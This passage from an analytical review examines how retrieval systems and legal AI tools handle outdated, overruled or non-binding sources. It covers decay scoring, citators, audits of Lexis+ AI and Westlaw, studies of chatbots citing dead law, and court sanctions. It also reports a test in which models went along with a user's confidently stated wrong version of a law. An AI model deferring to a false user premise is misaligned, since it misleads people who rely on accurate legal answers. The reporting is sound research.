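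The test was almost certain to produce this result. The two statements in each pair had no dates and differed only in the value, and the later one was always right. A model using plain retrieval could not tell which came later, while the ledger applies the same rule Yadav used to choose the right answers. A fairer comparison would have given the plain-retrieval model the date of each statement. The system correctly extracted about 97% of the facts in these simple sentences but only about 44% in messier text, and Yadav set that harder test aside as flawed.

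The rule would also fail in the Cleveland case. The two circuits' decisions would have the same subject and relation but different values, so the ledger would retire the older one, even though it binds the judge. A designer could add the court to each entry, so that a decision could be retired only by a court with the power to overrule it. Someone would then have to supply the rules about which courts have that power.

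### Scores that fall with age

Other designers keep every document in the search and lower its score as it gets older. Xu's system, SmartVector, combines similarity with three other scores. One is for freshness,

freshness = 2^(−age in days / 30),

which halves every 30 days. Another is for confidence, which starts at a value set by the type of source (0.90 for a policy document, 0.30 for a chat message) and halves at the same rate, before adjustments for users' feedback. The last rewards documents with many links to others.

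A policy document from 60 days ago therefore has a confidence of 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.23, which is lower than the roughly 0.29 for a chat message from yesterday. A designer can also give a document validity dates, and a document outside those dates gets a freshness of 0.05. But the freshness of a document within its dates keeps falling, and drops below 0.05 after about 130 days. As Xu states the formula, a statute in force for a year would get a lower freshness score than a repealed one.

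On Xu's own test of invented company policies, SmartVector nevertheless raised accuracy from 31.2% to 61.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions about a past date, which plain retrieval almost always got wrong. Freshness alone reached 66.7%, as did the full system without its confidence score. That score was the only part that considered who had issued a document, so the result is a little discouraging for attempts to account for authority by adding another weight to a formula. However, the score also included age, so the test can't show how a score based only on the source would have done.

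*Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses different rates of decay for different facts. A six-month-old potassium reading is of little use for judging a patient's condition today, but her blood type is the same. The researchers used the records of 100 patients to look for the rate at which search worked best for each kind of information. Laboratory results needed the fastest decay, and diagnoses did best with none.

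The researchers also tested ranking by age on 897 questions about news articles. Favouring the newest articles lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 38.1%. Favouring articles close to the date in question raised accuracy to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that date, and to 45.9% when a program worked it out from the question. Many of the questions were evidently about the past, for which the newest article is often the wrong one.

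No rate of decay would suit the law. A precedent's validity does not fade gradually:

valid(t) = 1 if start ≤ t < end, and 0 otherwise.

*Chevron* bound lower courts for forty years, until the Supreme Court overruled it. If a retrieval system had lowered its rank quickly with age, the system would have discarded it decades too early. If the system had lowered its rank slowly, it would still rank highly now. Ranking partly by date brought only modest gains in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

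### Weighing conflicting documents while writing

If a search still returns conflicting documents, a designer can change how the model uses them. A language model writes one token at a time by scoring the possible next tokens. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adjust these scores at every step:

z = z_all + ε (z_best − z_worst).

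z_all holds the scores when the model is given all the documents, z_best the scores when it is given only the most trusted document, and z_worst the scores when it is given only the least trusted. The weight ε, between 0 and 1, grows with the difference in trust. The method measures trust in a document by adding two numbers: the probability the model assigns to the document containing enough information to answer the question, and how firmly the model predicts the next token from that document.

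The test used questions about invented companies, each with one current document and several that were outdated, false or irrelevant. The method raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. The two other models, also fairly small, made similar gains and stayed below 21%.

The gains may be so small because of how the method measures trust. An outdated guideline usually contains enough information to answer a question, and a model can predict the next word from it as confidently as from the current one. The models also saw a document's date only if the text mentioned it. Li and colleagues left out conflicts of authority, so the test does not measure whether a model can choose between a binding document and a persuasive one.

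### Tests by a system's own designers

The designers of these systems also chose the questions, the rival systems and the scoring, and some of those choices matter a great deal. About half of VersionRAG's software questions ask for a list of versions or a change, which plain retrieval is poorly equipped to answer. VersionRAG includes equal numbers of each question type to measure each ability, but people who consult a manual or a statute probably ask mostly about its content. The rival graph systems also ran with standard settings and were not tuned for the task.

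Still, Stuhlmann and colleagues checked their work much more thoroughly than the others. They audited 120 of their model answers and found two wrong and two partly wrong. They also checked 306 of the automated judge's decisions by hand, without knowing which system had given each answer. The judge had wrongly accepted 9 of 30 answers from TG-RAG but none of 144 from VersionRAG and its reduced version, so scoring errors don't explain VersionRAG's lead. Xu ran his tests on invented policies with a single random seed. His paper describes 138 questions, but the percentages in its main table fit 141, which suggests nobody checked the figures closely.

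Results that count against a designer's own idea deserve more trust than the headline figures, because they would not help to sell a system. Stuhlmann and colleagues reported that a simple filter did nearly as well as their graph on most tasks. Xu reported that his confidence score made the answers worse. Syed and colleagues built a check to warn when an answer relied on stale evidence, and reported that it predicted correct answers no better than chance.

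The evidence is good that filtering by version beats plain retrieval when the versions are labeled correctly, because the gain was large with all four models, in both software and law. The size of the gain on another collection is much harder to predict. Plain retrieval alone scored from 21% to 58% on VersionRAG's two tests, depending on the subject and the model. A law firm or hospital would have to measure the gain on its own documents.

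### Memory, search and the full documents

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, August 2026) tests nine models on customs law in Bangladesh, where officials often change duty rates and exemptions. Its 3,050 questions draw on 644 official documents from 1969 to 2025. Models answered from memory, with up to ten clauses from an ordinary similarity search, or with the full documents that contained the answer. The researchers did not enter a retrieval system of their own design. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for GPT-5.2, which had the best average from memory and with full documents. Newer models have since overtaken all nine.

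| Task | From memory | Retrieved clauses | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rule in one named document | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Give the rule in force on a stated date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Give the rule in force at, say, "three years later" | 11.1 | 32.4 | 59.7 |
| Put several changes in order | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
| Give the right rule when the prompt states a wrong version | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |
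| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |

Models answered questions about a single document as well with search as with the full documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with retrieved clauses (94.1%) than with full documents (88.0%), perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to read. Search did much worse than full documents when the answer depended on a series of amendments, since missing one could lead to the wrong order or the wrong rule in force. The search did not use dates, so a system like VersionRAG might reduce this gap.

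Given the right documents, GPT-5.2 still gave a wrong or incomplete answer to a quarter of the questions about a stated date. When a prompt began by confidently stating a superseded or otherwise wrong version, no model gave a fully correct answer more than 27.6% of the time, even with the official text supplied. The wrong version in this task came from the prompt, so the result shows that models followed a false statement by the user. It doesn't support the claim in Sobhani and colleagues' summary that models prefer what they remember to the text supplied.

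The strict scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. If the expected answer contained one date, a model that gave the right duty rate but left out the date scored zero. Two experts judged about 95% of the questions and answers to be factually correct, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

### Filtering by court

None of these comparisons involves courts, although every opinion names the court that issued it, which already provides the data for a simple court filter. CourtListener, a free database of American court records, lets users limit a search to particular courts and dates. Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide* gives the example of finding Fifth Circuit decisions from the last five years that cite *Miranda v. Arizona* and mention drugs.

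To help the judge in Cleveland, a system would need to derive a list of courts from her location and the subject of her question, and to separate published from unpublished opinions. It could then group the results as binding or persuasive.

Removing everything outside the list would be a mistake. A superseded edition of a software manual is usually useless to someone with the new version, but a Ninth Circuit decision may help a judge in Cleveland if her own circuit has never considered the question. Adding points for a court's rank, as Legal-R1 does for Chinese courts, has the opposite problem, because a close match from the wrong circuit can still come first. Labeling sources avoids both errors, provided the model uses the labels.

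A court filter also can't show whether a decision is still good law. A search limited to the Supreme Court would return *Chevron*.

### Where the status data come from

The UK's National Archives publishes Acts as they stood on successive dates, with notes on the amendments, and Stuhlmann and colleagues built their legal test from these texts. In a sample of ten changes that they had expected to find only by comparing versions, nine were stated in a note. Sobhani and colleagues used separate customs orders, each of which altered earlier ones, so a model had to reconstruct the rule in force. Such tools may therefore work better in some legal systems than in others partly because of what governments publish.

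Commercial citators are the main sources for tracking the status of United States court decisions, but they make many errors and require paid subscriptions. Several newer companies are using AI to build rivals. LawSites' *Free Legal Research Site Descrybe.ai Launches a Paid Suite* (2025) mentions citators from Descrybe, Paxton AI and vLex. Filevine launched one in September 2026, and the company's own chief executive claims that it performs at least as well as the leading two (Ambrogi, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, 2026). Legora, a Swedish company, also plans a citator but is hiring a team of attorney-editors as well, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

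The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, is building an open citator with language models. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes a first test on about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, 149 of which the Court had overruled. A program found each citation to these opinions in later opinions and gave the model the six sentences on either side. It also labeled the text as coming from the majority, a concurrence or a dissent, because a dissenting judge's statement that a precedent is no longer good law does not overrule it.

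Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, caught more than 90% of the overruled cases. Gao does not give its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, but the other published figures imply that it was between about 67% and 80%. Precision would fall sharply in ordinary use, because overruled cases made up about 15% of the test but are far rarer in real citations. If precision was 75%, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the good cases. At those rates, if only 1 in 100 cited cases is overruled, checking 10,000 citations would produce about 90 correct warnings and more than 500 false ones. Newer models may well do better, but any citator needs a very low rate of false alarms to be useful.

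To measure this properly, the project recruited legal experts to label citations by hand. At least two people read each case, and a third decides if they disagree. By September 2025, they had settled the labels of nearly 4,000 citations from Supreme Court cases, according to *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025). The labels include "Ambiguous", for citations the experts could not agree on. The citator can answer "Unverifiable" when the model's confidence is low or there is little evidence. A user who sees that label knows to read the case, which is much safer than relying on a wrong "good law" label.

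The Free Law Project promised in *Our 2025 Director's Letter* to launch the citator in 2026. On 17 November, Hicks (2026) wrote in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the project was still building and testing it, and recommended a commercial citator for spotting overturned cases in the meantime. Gao's progress report also left for later the work of determining which courts can overrule which and following a case through its appeals. Without that work, a citator can show that a court rejected a decision but not whether that court could overrule it.

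The lack of open status data has limited at least one system in real use. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a search tool they built with New Jersey's public defenders. They considered including all state and federal case law but decided against it because the tool could not tell which decisions were still good law. They cite an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

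The tool instead searches the office's own material, which consists of 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. Experienced lawyers wrote the briefs, and the other documents include alerts about overturned cases. In trials of the tool, defenders rated 66% of the passages they reviewed as relevant.

This choice reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A brief from 2003 may rely on a case that a court has since overruled, and nothing in the brief will show that. The tool displays each brief's filing date, but a defender still has to check the cases a brief cites before relying on them. If her search doesn't also turn up the office's alert about an overturned case, she needs a citator to learn that the case was overturned.

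## Audits of research tools and reports of errors in use

New Jersey's public defenders left general case law out of their search tool because they could not tell which decisions were still good law. The two largest American legal publishers have that information in their citators, LexisNexis in Shepard's and Thomson Reuters in KeyCite, which is part of its Westlaw service. Both began selling research tools built on language models in late 2023. Researchers have since audited these tools and some of their rivals, and judges have written well over a thousand decisions about AI errors in court filings.

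### Three legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. They put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024, so the results describe the products as they were more than two years ago. They registered the questions in advance, which kept them from choosing questions based on the tools' errors. Seventy of the questions concerned splits between circuits, overturned cases or new developments in the law.

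The researchers graded every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. They call a correct answer misgrounded if it describes a cited source incorrectly or cites one that does not apply. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but an answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

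Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to govern the question. If a tool answers a question about Ohio law with an accurate summary of a Ninth Circuit decision, the answer is grounded under the usual definition but not under theirs.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on just over one in six. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers or no answer to 62% of the questions. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes. When another researcher regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades, the two sets of grades matched 85% of the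 time, so some of these answers were hard even for lawyers to classify.

### Mistakes about rank and currency

Some of the hallucinations were mistakes about which court outranks which. Westlaw's tool answered that the Supreme Court of Nebraska had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can reverse the US Supreme Court, and the Nebraska decision did not mention *Millbrook*. In another answer, the tool correctly described what a Ninth Circuit panel had held but credited it to the full court, which had overruled the panel.

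Lexis+ AI made a less obvious mistake about Eleventh Circuit law. It answered that the circuit had not settled what an employee must prove to show that her employer punished her for taking family leave, and it cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* and two other decisions as evidence of disagreement. But *Lapham* was the controlling case, and the others were older rulings by lower courts. Anyone who read the three opinions without regard to the courts' rank would conclude that the law was unsettled. A lawyer who believed the answer might have spent her client's money arguing a point the circuit had already decided.

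Other mistakes concerned overruled law. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court judged abortion laws by whether they placed an "undue burden" on women. It overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. Two years later, Lexis+ AI still gave the undue burden test as current law. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey* but had not itself been overturned. A lawyer who looked up *Reynolds* in a citator would have found no sign that the test was no longer law. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the old test, and cited three articles that all discussed the end of *Casey*, including one whose title mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

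Westlaw's tool may have made its reliance on overruled cases harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues saw it many times repeat a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. One such statement, about the powers of courts of equity, came from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue, and a reader could trace it only through the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the filter removed the citation that would have alerted the reader but left the overruled law in the answer. Designers who filter cases by status therefore have to do it before the model writes.

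A correct grade for a tool's answer can become outdated when the law changes. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes when asked whether people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. This was a mistake in spring 2024, because the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on possession unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*, and the article the tool cited reported that ruling. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the decision and upheld the ban, so the same answer a few months later would have deserved a much better grade.

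Magesh and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by likely cause. One category, "inapplicable authority", covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction or court, sources about the wrong statute, and overruled cases. It contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives roughly 6% to 8% of all questions. Some of these errors did not involve rank or date, such as citing a case on tax court deadlines in answer to a question about bankruptcy. Better status records would not have fixed most of Westlaw's mistakes, since 61% of its hallucinations involved reasoning errors, often about documents that seemed relevant.

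The researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test the companies' claims that retrieval had nearly eliminated hallucinations, so none of these figures estimates how often the tools misled ordinary users.

### A 2025 test in which AI products beat lawyers

*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, looks much more favourable to AI tools. In July 2025 the company tested ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 research questions from large law firms. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products averaged 74% to 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%.

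The score was 50% accuracy, 40% authoritativeness (Vals AI's term for the quality of the cited sources) and 10% clear presentation. The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. On authoritativeness they averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT, probably because they searched their own legal databases while ChatGPT searched the open web. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that needed the latest information.

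The products scored 14 points lower on average on questions that involved several jurisdictions, although ChatGPT's score did not fall. There were only 14 such questions, so a few bad answers could account for much of the gap. Newer models showed a similar weakness in Vals AI's later benchmark.

The scoring rules treat the wrong rank of source as a small fault. Graders gave up to 3 points for accuracy, 3 for authoritativeness and 2 for presentation, so the score for an answer was

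score = 50 × (accuracy / 3) + 40 × (authoritativeness / 3) + 10 × (presentation / 2).

An answer earned 2 of the 3 points for authoritativeness if its sources were relevant but weaker than the expected ones. The rules list examples of weaker sources, including decisions from a non-binding jurisdiction and law that a legislature has amended or replaced. An answer that reached the right conclusion, read well and cited only sources like these would therefore get

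50 + 40 × (2/3) + 10 = 86.7,

which is well above the average of every product in the test. This is defensible if the aim is to measure how useful an answer is, since a lawyer can often find the binding case from a persuasive one. But a high score does not show that a product can tell them apart.

Each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law to answer this question", because some of the products let users choose where to search. Vals AI acknowledges that the test may therefore not have fully measured the products' ability to find sources. The instructions also specified which jurisdiction's law to look for, which the judge in Cleveland would want a model to work out for itself. In one question that the company later discarded, the instruction accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four products identified the error and applied the right law,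 as did the lawyers, which is encouraging, although it is the result of a single question.

The answer key for another question went out of date within months. The question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The expected answer, correct as of March 2025, was three, including Colorado, with a note that Colorado's law would lapse on 1 July. Vals AI collected the products' answers in the first three weeks of July. ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in force, but it cited an article and not the laws themselves. None of the specialised products mentioned Colorado.

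### How the two audits fit together

Legal AI probably improved somewhat between the 2024 and 2025 audits, but the audits can't show by how much because no product appears in both. Headlines reported that legal AI hallucinated on up to a third of questions in 2024 and outperformed lawyers in 2025. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are not among the companies in the Vals AI report. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so those that expected to do badly could stay out.

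The audits also count errors differently. Take an answer that reaches the right conclusion and cites the right case but adds another case that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues would probably call it misgrounded, and therefore a hallucination. Vals AI's graders would give it 1 point of 3 for authoritativeness. With full marks for everything else, its score would be

50 + 40 × (1/3) + 10 = 73.3.

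That is almost the average score of the weakest AI product. In principle, a product could score in the seventies in Vals AI's evaluation and still hallucinate on every question under the stricter definition.

Unlike the earlier audit, Vals AI also compared the products with lawyers, who scored 69%. The gap between the lawyers and the products may reflect style as much as knowledge. The company notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which often lost points for omitting parts of the reference answer, and that they scored zero less often than the products. In the published examples, only the lawyers understood that a question about a "sponsor" and a "broker" concerned securities. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% on it, and some took it to be about real estate.

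The ideal audit of whether tools can identify binding sources would use Vals AI's questions from practice and its comparison with humans. It would also report separately how often an answer relied on a source that did not bind the court or no longer applied, because an average that mixes those errors with poor formatting is of little use to a judge.

### Overruled cases in chatbots' answers

In a 2026 study, Swidey measured how often AI models cite what he calls dead law, meaning authority that courts have overruled, abrogated, vacated or "otherwise negatively treated". He put the same legal questions to Grok-3, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and collected 805 citations. A search of CourtListener confirmed that 441 were real, and 30 of those (6.8%) were to dead law. The four models' rates ranged from 5.8% to 7.9%. He also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on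 the same questions, and its rate was 6.1%. More capable models than these five are now available.

Swidey argues that these citations are more dangerous to a lawyer than invented ones because they pass the obvious checks. The case exists, its name and page number are right, and the model may have described it accurately. That argument is persuasive, but the 6.8% figure is much less certain, because language models both produced the answers and checked them.

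His system used models from two different companies to check later opinions citing each case for signs of negative treatment. To validate it, he ran it on 64 Supreme Court cases that he knew the Court had overruled. The first stage caught 62 of them (96.9%), and the full system confirmed or flagged all 64. So the system seems unlikely to miss a famous overruling. But the 441 citations in the study presumably included many cases that were still good law, and because the test used only overruled cases, it didn't measure how often the system would wrongly flag a valid one.

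That rate matters a great deal when most cases are good. The Free Law Project's first test of its AI citator implied that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of good cases. If Swidey's system did the same, it would produce about 22 false alarms in 441 citations, most of the 30 that he reports. Requiring two models to agree should help. If each wrongly flagged 5% of good cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one good case in 400. But models trained on similar text tend to misread the same passages, so the true rate is probably between one in 400 and 5%. A much-cited case also has more later opinions for the models to misread. In the benchmark by Demir and Canbaz, the model that did best on broad labels gave a negative label to half of the ten neutral citations.

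The count of 30 could also be too low, because it excludes another 17 citations on which the two models disagreed. If all 17 were dead law, the rate would be 10.7%.

Some of the 30 may have been good authority if Swidey's last category, "otherwise negatively treated", includes cases that a later court only criticised or distinguished. A court can also overrule a case on one point and leave the rest in force. And a model may cite an overruled case correctly, for example by explaining that *Chevron* was the law until 2024. A lawyer would have to read each of the 30 answers to find out whether it relied on law that no longer applied.

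The differences between models are too small to support strong conclusions. Grok-3 invented no cases but cited dead law at the highest rate, and Swidey reports an inverse correlation between the two kinds of error, based on only four models. If each model supplied about a quarter of the confirmed citations, the best and the worst differed by only two or three cases.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, provide firmer evidence about invented cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, meaning that the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited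 more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for automated citation checkers, with categories based on errors in actual filings. It covers citations that do not exist, mismatched names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Liu and colleagues did not look for real cases that courts had overruled, or for cases from the wrong court, and their benchmark does not cover them either. Even if such a checker worked perfectly, it would not warn a lawyer that her best case had been overruled two years earlier.

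### Mistakes that reached a court

The clearest report of an error about binding authority comes from a defamation suit against Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Coomer v. Lindell Order to Show Cause* (2025) describes nearly thirty defective citations in one brief from his lawyers. The brief cited some cases that did not exist. It also misstated whether some decisions came from "a binding authority" such as the Tenth Circuit, whose published decisions federal judges in Colorado must follow. Presenting a decision from another circuit as the Tenth Circuit's wrongly implies that the judge must follow it.

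Judge Nina Wang sanctioned two of the lawyers that July. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*, she wrote that neither had explained how the errors could have arisen without generative AI or "gross carelessness by counsel". One said he had filed the wrong document by mistake.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes a later order in which the court found that a post-trial filing had again attributed a principle to binding Tenth Circuit authority and cited the wrong case for it. The court called the repetition "inexplicable" and held that the lawyers' duty was the same whether or not anyone had used AI. Because the court did not decide whether anyone had, and people misattributed cases long before chatbots existed, the episode is weak evidence about language models.

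*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database, lists court decisions about material that AI made up or got wrong. Two entries from November 2025 involve repealed law. The first, *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, is a federal case in Colorado and carries the database's label for outdated law. The lawyer's filing also contained four invented cases and four misrepresented ones, and the court fined the lawyer $3,000 and later added $25,000 in costs. In the second, a person without a lawyer brought a claim against Québec's minister of social solidarity before an administrative tribunal. That filing relied on a repealed provision and misquoted another legal text.

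Charlotin names no AI tool in either entry. He marks the use of AI in *Lewis* as implied and lists the tool in the Québec case as unidentified. Someone working from an old copy of a statute could have made the same mistake about the repealed law. The invented cases in *Lewis* make AI a more likely explanation there, but they also make it impossible to tell what penalty, if any, the court would have imposed for the mistake about the repealed law alone.

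Some court filings prepared with paid professional tools have contained errors. In *United States v. Burke*, a criminal case in Florida, a lawyer prepared a motion in 2025 with Westlaw's AI tools and a research mode of GPT-4.5. Charlotin's entry lists 13 false quotations from cases and 4 misrepresented cases, but does not show which tool produced which errors. Demir reports that in October 2026 another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

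An error in a filing can end up in the databases that lawyers use to check it. In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited *Varghese*, an airline case that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to the Eleventh Circuit. The judge attached a copy of the fake opinion to his own as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded its full text, with working links to the citations inside it. They removed the text within days and now show it only as an image. Until then, a search tool could have retrieved the fake opinion from a source that lawyers trust.

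Courts and bar associations have responded with new rules, most of them aimed at fabricated citations. In May 2026 Florida's supreme court began requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, and Texas has proposed that filers vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir. An accurate citation to a repealed statute would satisfy all these rules as worded here. Lawyers have older duties that cover this problem, such as the duty to tell a court about binding decisions against them, but people who represent themselves with a chatbot's help may assume that the new rules list everything they need to check.

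### Why counts of reports are not error rates

Charlotin's database listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. When Demir wrote that autumn, it listed 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 decisions, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. These counts show that the problem is common and that courts are dealing with more of it, but they don't measure how often AI tools make mistakes.

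The number of recorded cases varies by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 cases from the United States. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis had put its warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw had put its own on 797. The highest count is about a third above the lowest, although all three sources are trying to count roughly the same thing. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgement calls.

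A report requires a chain of events, which can be written as

reports = F × e × c × p.

The number of error reports in the database depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, what share of those filings contain an error, how often someone catches the error, and how often the court then writes about it in a way that gets it into the database. Only the share with errors reflects the reliability of the tools and the care of the people using them. If the number of filings grew from 10,000 to 40,000 in a year while the share with errors fell from 4% to 2%, the number of faulty filings would double from 400 to 800. If the other two rates stayed the same, the number of reports would also double, even though each filing had become half as likely to contain an error.

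Citations to overruled or repealed law are much less likely than invented cases to reach the database. Any clerk who looks up an invented citation and finds nothing knows that something is wrong, and will probably suspect AI. To catch an overruled case, someone has to check its later history. A judge who does so may write that the case is no longer good law without mentioning AI, because lawyers have always made that mistake. The judge's decision would then not be added to the database.

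This may explain why the label for repealed law is so rare. Of 50 entries dated from 4 to 17 November 2025, two have it, while 39 have the label for fabricated material. If courts caught and reported half of all filings with invented cases but only one in forty of those with outdated law, the 39 reports of fabrication would represent 78 filings and the two reports of outdated law would represent 80, so the two problems would be about equally common. Nobody knows the real proportions, and these only illustrate how far the counts could mislead.

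Audits can supply the error rate missing from reports of errors in use, but researchers choose the questions and nobody files the answers, so that rate may not hold for real filings. Estimating the rate in real use would require a random sample of ordinary filings, including those that no judge complained about. Lawyers would have to check whether each cited authority exists and supports the point made, and look up its later history and which court issued it. Filings from before 2022 would provide a baseline for how often people cited outdated or non-binding law without a chatbot.

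### Official health advice that conflicts

In law, a hierarchy of courts settles many conflicts between official sources, but no such hierarchy can settle recent conflicts in American vaccine policy. For decades, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, both recommended hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. In December 2025, the CDC dropped the general recommendation for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus and left the decision to parents and their doctors. The academy continued to recommend a dose at birth for these babies.

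A paediatrician could lawfully follow either body, so both were persuasive sources for her, and the federal agency's advice was not automatically better medicine. But other laws gave federal recommendations binding effects for other people making other decisions. Most private health plans must cover the vaccines that the CDC recommends on the advice of its expert committee, and in 2025 several states still tied pharmacists' power to give vaccines to that committee's recommendations.

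A chatbot could fail here in several ways. It could repeat the old joint advice as if it were current, as models sometimes do in tests on revised guidelines. It could give the academy's advice but cite the CDC, which is what Magesh and colleagues call misgrounded. Or it could present one body's view as "the official recommendation" without mentioning the other, so a parent might not learn that there was anything to discuss with a doctor.

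Auditors of chatbots and clinical search tools could adapt the legal method to catch these errors. They could ask about the same baby as of November 2025 and as of January 2026. The answers should differ on the CDC's position but not on the academy's. They could then ask as a parent, a pharmacist in a named state and an insurer. The medical evidence would be the same for all three, but the pharmacist and the insurer would also need to know which recommendation they were legally required to follow. Graders would have to record the date of every answer, because federal advice on vaccines changed several times in 2025.
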